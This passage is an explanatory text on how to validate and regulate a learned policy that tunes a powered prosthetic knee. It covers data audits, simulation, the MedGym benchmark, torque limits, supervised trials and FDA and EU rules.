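The team starts the audit by checking what each recorded action means. Zhao warns that a hospital record may show what a doctor ordered rather than what the patient received. In a knee, the log may show that the controller requested more torque than the motor could produce. The team also has to count people, not just adjustments. The 40 fittings contain about 2,400 adjustments, but if only two wearers weighed over 100 kilograms, the records provide little evidence about heavy people.

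The team should also ask prosthetists about reasons that nobody recorded, such as reducing the stiffness because the socket hurt.

With 60 adjustments in each fitting, importance sampling over whole fittings would be useless. The team could instead estimate the result of following the policy for the next three adjustments and then returning to the prosthetist's practice. The team is more likely to be able to answer this narrower question from the records. It should make the estimate on data from held-out wearers and compare the policy with a simple rule, such as changing stiffness in proportion to the knee's error.

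In stress tests, the team looks for conditions that make the policy fail, such as a heavier wearer or a sensor that drops out. Zhao recommends reporting the range of conditions in which a policy remains acceptable. If the knee policy works for people between 55 and 100 kilograms at speeds of 0.6 to 1.0 metres per second, the team can limit the first sessions to those people and speeds. The team should also vary the weights in the reward. If a small change in the weights produces a very different policy, Zhao concludes that there is a problem in the study's specification and that no policy can be reported as the best.

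The FDA suggests checking that a device meets its specifications across all combinations of adjustable values. Twelve settings with five levels each give about 244 million combinations, too many to test physically. Testing only the highest and lowest value of each setting leaves 4,096 combinations, which a machine could run in about half a day at ten strides per combination. The worst combination may lie between the extremes, so the team would also need to search the rest in simulation.

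### When a simulated patient is believable

A policy can exploit errors in the simulator that trained it, and testing it in the same simulator won't reveal them. The FDA says developers generally use different patient models to design a controller and to evaluate it, and recommends comparing a model's predictions with independent data. For the knee, the team could predict how new wearers would walk with settings absent from the simulator's training data, then check the predictions against recordings of them walking with those settings. The simulated wearers also need to change their habits over hundreds of strides, because this adaptation is the main difficulty with knees.

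The evidence a simulator needs depends on its purpose. One that predicts the knee's angle to within two degrees may be accurate enough to rank settings but unable to predict falls. The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) therefore ties the required evidence to risk. It covers models based on physics or known mechanisms, so it would suit a simulator that calculates a leg's motion from forces. According to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*, the guidance does not apply to standalone machine-learning models. A team whose simulator is a neural network fitted to walking records could still submit the results, but it would have to agree with the agency on how to show their credibility.

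### What MedGym adds

Researchers can't easily compare their policies when each group develops its own simulator. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) offers a shared set of simulated patients, made mainly from the sepsis records in MIMIC-III, with a separate model fitted to each of 770 patients. Each model predicts how six measurements, including oxygen and lactate, change under a given level of oxygen, vasopressor and fluid. It combines simplified equations of physiology with a neural network, and takes the length of the time interval as an input. A policy can therefore act at irregular times, and researchers can check whether lactate became dangerous between two decisions.

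For the offline test, Wang and colleagues recorded the decisions of a policy trained online on each patient's own model. They then trained offline policies on these records and ran them on the models of ten patients. Lower SOFA scores are better.

| Policy | SOFA after 96 hours | Time with lactate below 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour policy | 5.16 | 100% |
| Guarded conservative Q-learning, one policy per patient | 5.82 | 99.9% |
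| Guarded conservative Q-learning, one policy for all | 7.06 | 89.6% |
| Deep Q-network, one policy per patient | 7.81 | 83.7% |
| Deep Q-network, one policy for all | 9.34 | 78.8% |

The guarded version of conservative Q-learning adds a penalty for poorly supported states and actions. It did better than the plain deep Q-network, but neither algorithm beat the behaviour policy on average. The personal policies relied on models fitted to each patient's complete record, which a hospital doesn't have at admission, so it could use only the policies trained for everyone. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the personal policies' results as an upper bound on the benefit of personal treatment.

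MedGym's most important limit, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model can match a patient's record closely and still be wrong about treatments the patient did not receive. They describe MedGym as a benchmark for comparing algorithms, not a validated copy of real patients.

The sepsis version also treats vasopressors poorly. Its SOFA score rises with the vasopressor dose, the reward includes a further penalty for the drug, and the drug raises lactate in the simplified equations. Doctors give vasopressors to restore blood pressure, but blood pressure is not among the six measurements. A policy can therefore increase its reward by withholding the drug, without the fall in blood pressure that would follow in a real patient. The neural network might learn some of the drug's benefit, but only from records in which the sickest patients received the most. Wang and colleagues also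 resampled the measurements onto a common time grid and carried old values forward, so timing errors may remain despite the continuous-time model.

A second version, for acute low blood pressure, does include blood pressure, but its records are synthetic and its main safety measure counts only pressure that is too low. MedGym is most useful for finding algorithms that fail even in simplified patients. It has no prosthetic knee, so the knee team would have to build its own equivalent.

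### Torque limits and a safe fallback

On the bench, the team can connect the real knee to a computer model of the wearer. The model receives the motor's torque and sends back the resulting motion. This *hardware-in-the-loop* testing can reveal delays and motor limits that a fully simulated test may miss.

The device needs a limit on the torque itself, as well as on each setting, because the settings act together to produce the torque. Suppose the policy may choose a stiffness of up to 5 newton-metres per degree and an equilibrium angle of up to 20 degrees. If it chooses both maximums while the leg is straight, the spring alone produces 100 newton-metres of torque bending the knee, which could make it collapse under the wearer.

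It also needs a limit on sudden changes. With the knee at 5 degrees, moving from a stiffness of 2 and an equilibrium angle of 10 to the two maximums raises the torque from 10 to 75 newton-metres at once. The controller should apply new settings in small steps while the foot is off the ground. The FDA recommends considering limits on both the rate of change and the total delivered. For an insulin pump, the total includes insulin that the body has not yet responded to.

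A separate program should enforce these limits by blocking any action that exceeds them, whatever value the learned policy assigns to it. Suppose the reward function subtracts 10 points for exceeding the torque limit, but the new settings add an extra half point on each of the next 40 strides. Ignoring discounting, the policy gains 10 points by exceeding the limit. Zhao warns against relying on large penalties for this reason.

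A *fallback mode* takes over when the device detects a fault. For a pump, this may mean a preset dose of background insulin. A knee can't switch off, because it may be holding up the wearer. It could return to settings the person has already walked with, or strongly resist bending if its sensors become unreliable. The FDA advises designers to consider how long a user needs to respond. A wearer has a fraction of a second before a fall, so the knee has to switch to the fallback by itself. It should not resume learned tuning until someone has found the cause, because the same policy may repeat its error, as one of Li and colleagues' policies did.

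### Silent tests and supervised sessions

In a silent test, the prosthetist tunes the knee as usual while the policy runs on the same live data. The software records the policy's recommendations but hides them from everyone present, since a prosthetist who saw them might follow them. The team can find out whether readings arrive late, whether the live system processes them the same way the archived readings were processed, and how often the policy receives a state unlike those in its training data.

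A silent test can't show whether the recommendations work. If the policy recommends a higher stiffness and the prosthetist chooses a lower one, the next strides show only the effect of the prosthetist's choice. The number of wearers also limits what the test can rule out. Even if none of 20 wearers gets a dangerous recommendation, as many as 14% of all wearers could still get one, at the usual 95% confidence level.

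Supervised sessions come next. The FDA's 2013 guidance on early feasibility studies allows small trials, generally starting with fewer than ten people, before a device's design is final. In this example, participants would walk on a treadmill with handrails and a harness, and a prosthetist could restore the starting settings with one button. Participants would need repeated sessions to adapt to the new settings.

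The team should write down the criteria for ending a session. Reasonable criteria are that the participant asks to stop, discomfort rises by two points on a ten-point scale, the participant stumbles, or the knee enters its fallback mode twice. A participant who asks to stop shouldn't have to give a reason.

The whole study needs a stopping rule too. Suppose it stops when a second participant out of ten stumbles because of the policy. If the true chance of such a stumble is 5% per person, the rule would stop the study unnecessarily about 9% of the time. If the chance is 30%, it would stop the study about 85% of the time. Someone independent should decide whether the policy caused a stumble, because the developers have a reason to blame something else. Even if all ten people finish without injury, the true risk of injury per person could be as high as 26%, so these sessions can justify a larger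 trial but not unsupervised home use.

### Outcomes that matter to wearers

The controlled trial should compare the policy with a prosthetist's tuning on the same powered knee. If the comparison group wore a different knee, any benefit might come from the motor rather than the policy. Each participant could use both sets of settings at home for four weeks, in random order and without knowing which was which.

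The main outcome should be something a wearer would notice. The *Protocol for Personalizing MPK Prescription for Individuals With Transfemoral Amputation* (2024) lists the benefits of microprocessor knees, which adjust their behaviour by computer, over simpler ones: fewer falls, better balance, more comfort and confidence, and lower energy use.

Prosthetics trials are often too small to detect modest benefits. PlainTrial's *Clinical Outcomes With Non-Powered vs. Powered Prosthetic Knees by K2-level Amputees* lists a study with a target of 26 participants. If 26 people each try both the usual tuning and the policy's, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations, measured on the differences within each person. The trial would be much less informative about falls. If 20% of people fall in four weeks with usual tuning and 30% with the policy, about five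 and eight people would be expected to fall, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team would have to count stumbles as well and keep recording falls after the trial.

The choice of participants also matters, because a policy that is safe for people at K4, the most active group, may not be safe for people at K2, who have limited walking ability and may be less able to recover from a stumble. Wurdeman and Johansson (2022) planned a comparison for the K4 group in *Clinical Outcomes with MPKs vs. Powered Prosthetic Knees by K4-level Transfemoral Amputees*.

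### When a clinician can override the policy

If a prosthetist can reject the policy's adjustments, the trial tests the policy and the prosthetist together. Suppose 10 of every 100 recommended adjustments are harmful. A careful prosthetist who rejects nine of the harmful ones leaves the wearer with one, while a prosthetist who trusts the software and rejects three leaves the wearer with seven. A trial with the first prosthetist would not show that the policy is safe with the second.

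Researchers should record each time a prosthetist overrides the policy, and why, and should keep every participant in their assigned group when analyzing the results. Leaving out the people whose prosthetist overrode the policy would remove many of its worst recommendations from the results. Zhao adds that researchers should check whether the recommendations change what clinicians write in the record, since a later policy may learn from that record.

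Overrides are also a weak safeguard if clinicians stop paying attention. The FDA warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to believe a machine without checking, and of clinicians losing skills they no longer practise. If a device's instructions rely on a person to notice danger and intervene, the agency recommends testing whether people can do so.

### A frozen policy or one that keeps learning

A frozen policy still changes the knee's settings for each wearer, but the rule for changing them stays the same, so everyone in the trial tests the same policy and the bench tests apply throughout. If the policy keeps learning, the last participant may use a very different version from the first. Suppose tuning succeeds for 50% of the early participants and 80% of the late ones. The average of 65% is not the success rate of either version, and the final policy may contain a new fault that the bench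 tests did not cover.

A frozen policy is easier to evaluate, but it may not suit a new wearer, as Li and colleagues found when they transferred one between users. If the policy needs to keep learning, a team can test the whole learning procedure. The team would start every participant from the same version, allow changes only within the tested limits, save each new version, and return to the starting one if performance falls. The results would then be evidence for the procedure rather than for the last policy it produced.

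### What US regulators require

In the US, 21 CFR Part 812 governs trials of investigational devices. Most trials need approval from an ethics board. If the device poses a significant risk, the sponsor also needs an *investigational device exemption* from the FDA, and may begin the trial 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency objects. The sponsor first judges whether the risk is significant, but the board or the FDA can disagree. A powered knee that could cause a serious fall may well qualify as a significant risk.

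The application has to include a risk analysis, a plan for monitoring the trial, and a report of earlier laboratory, animal and human tests that is adequate to justify the trial. The regulation sets no separate standard for policies learned from records. The audit, simulations, bench tests and silent test would be part of the justification, and a high off-policy estimate alone would be weak evidence about the risk of falling. Significant changes to the device during the trial generally need approval beforehand. For smaller changes made in response to information gathered during the trial, the sponsor can notify the agency within five working days. These rules are hard to apply to a policy that updates itself every few strides unless the original application describes how it learns and what limits it.

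The FDA's closed-loop guidance is not binding, but the agency says much of it can also support an application for a trial. The agency asks developers who use machine learning to describe the model, the training process, how they divided the data, and why the data represent the intended patients. The guidance concerns devices that measure and control something in the patient's body, so it clearly covers insulin pumps but may not formally cover a prosthetic knee that measures only its own angle and load. Its advice on limits, fallback modes and bench tests is useful for both.

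The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers updates after a device reaches the market. It lets a manufacturer describe planned changes in advance, along with how it will develop and test them and what effect they may have. If the agency authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. The knee's manufacturer might plan to retrain the policy every year on new fittings and release the new version only if it passes the same bench tests. Such a plan does not authorise changes during a trial before the device is marketed.

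### What the European Union requires

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation has governed these trials since May 2021. The sponsor applies to the country where the trial will take place and submits preclinical test results, including those for the software. An ethics committee also reviews the trial. Invasive devices in the middle risk classes and all devices in the highest class need the country's authorisation. For a non-invasive device in a lower class, such as an external knee, the trial can usually start once the country has accepted the application as complete, unless the ethics committee objects or national law requires more.

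The EU's AI Act adds duties for *high-risk* systems. A medical device that uses AI counts as high-risk if an independent certification organisation must assess it before sale. Manufacturers can usually certify devices in the lowest risk class themselves, so a prosthetic knee's class may decide whether these duties apply. The duties were due to start in August 2027 for AI in medical devices and other regulated products, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

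From then on, the manufacturer of a high-risk device will have to manage its risks, keep logs, provide for human oversight, and show that it is accurate and robust. For a policy learned from records, the data requirements may be the most demanding. The training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the manufacturer has to check them for gaps and biases. A dataset of forty fittings with only two heavy wearers would be hard to defend for a knee sold to people of every weight. If the policy keeps learning after sale, the manufacturer also has to prevent the policy's outputs from biasing what it learns next. Changes that the manufacturer planned and the first assessment covered will not require a new assessment.
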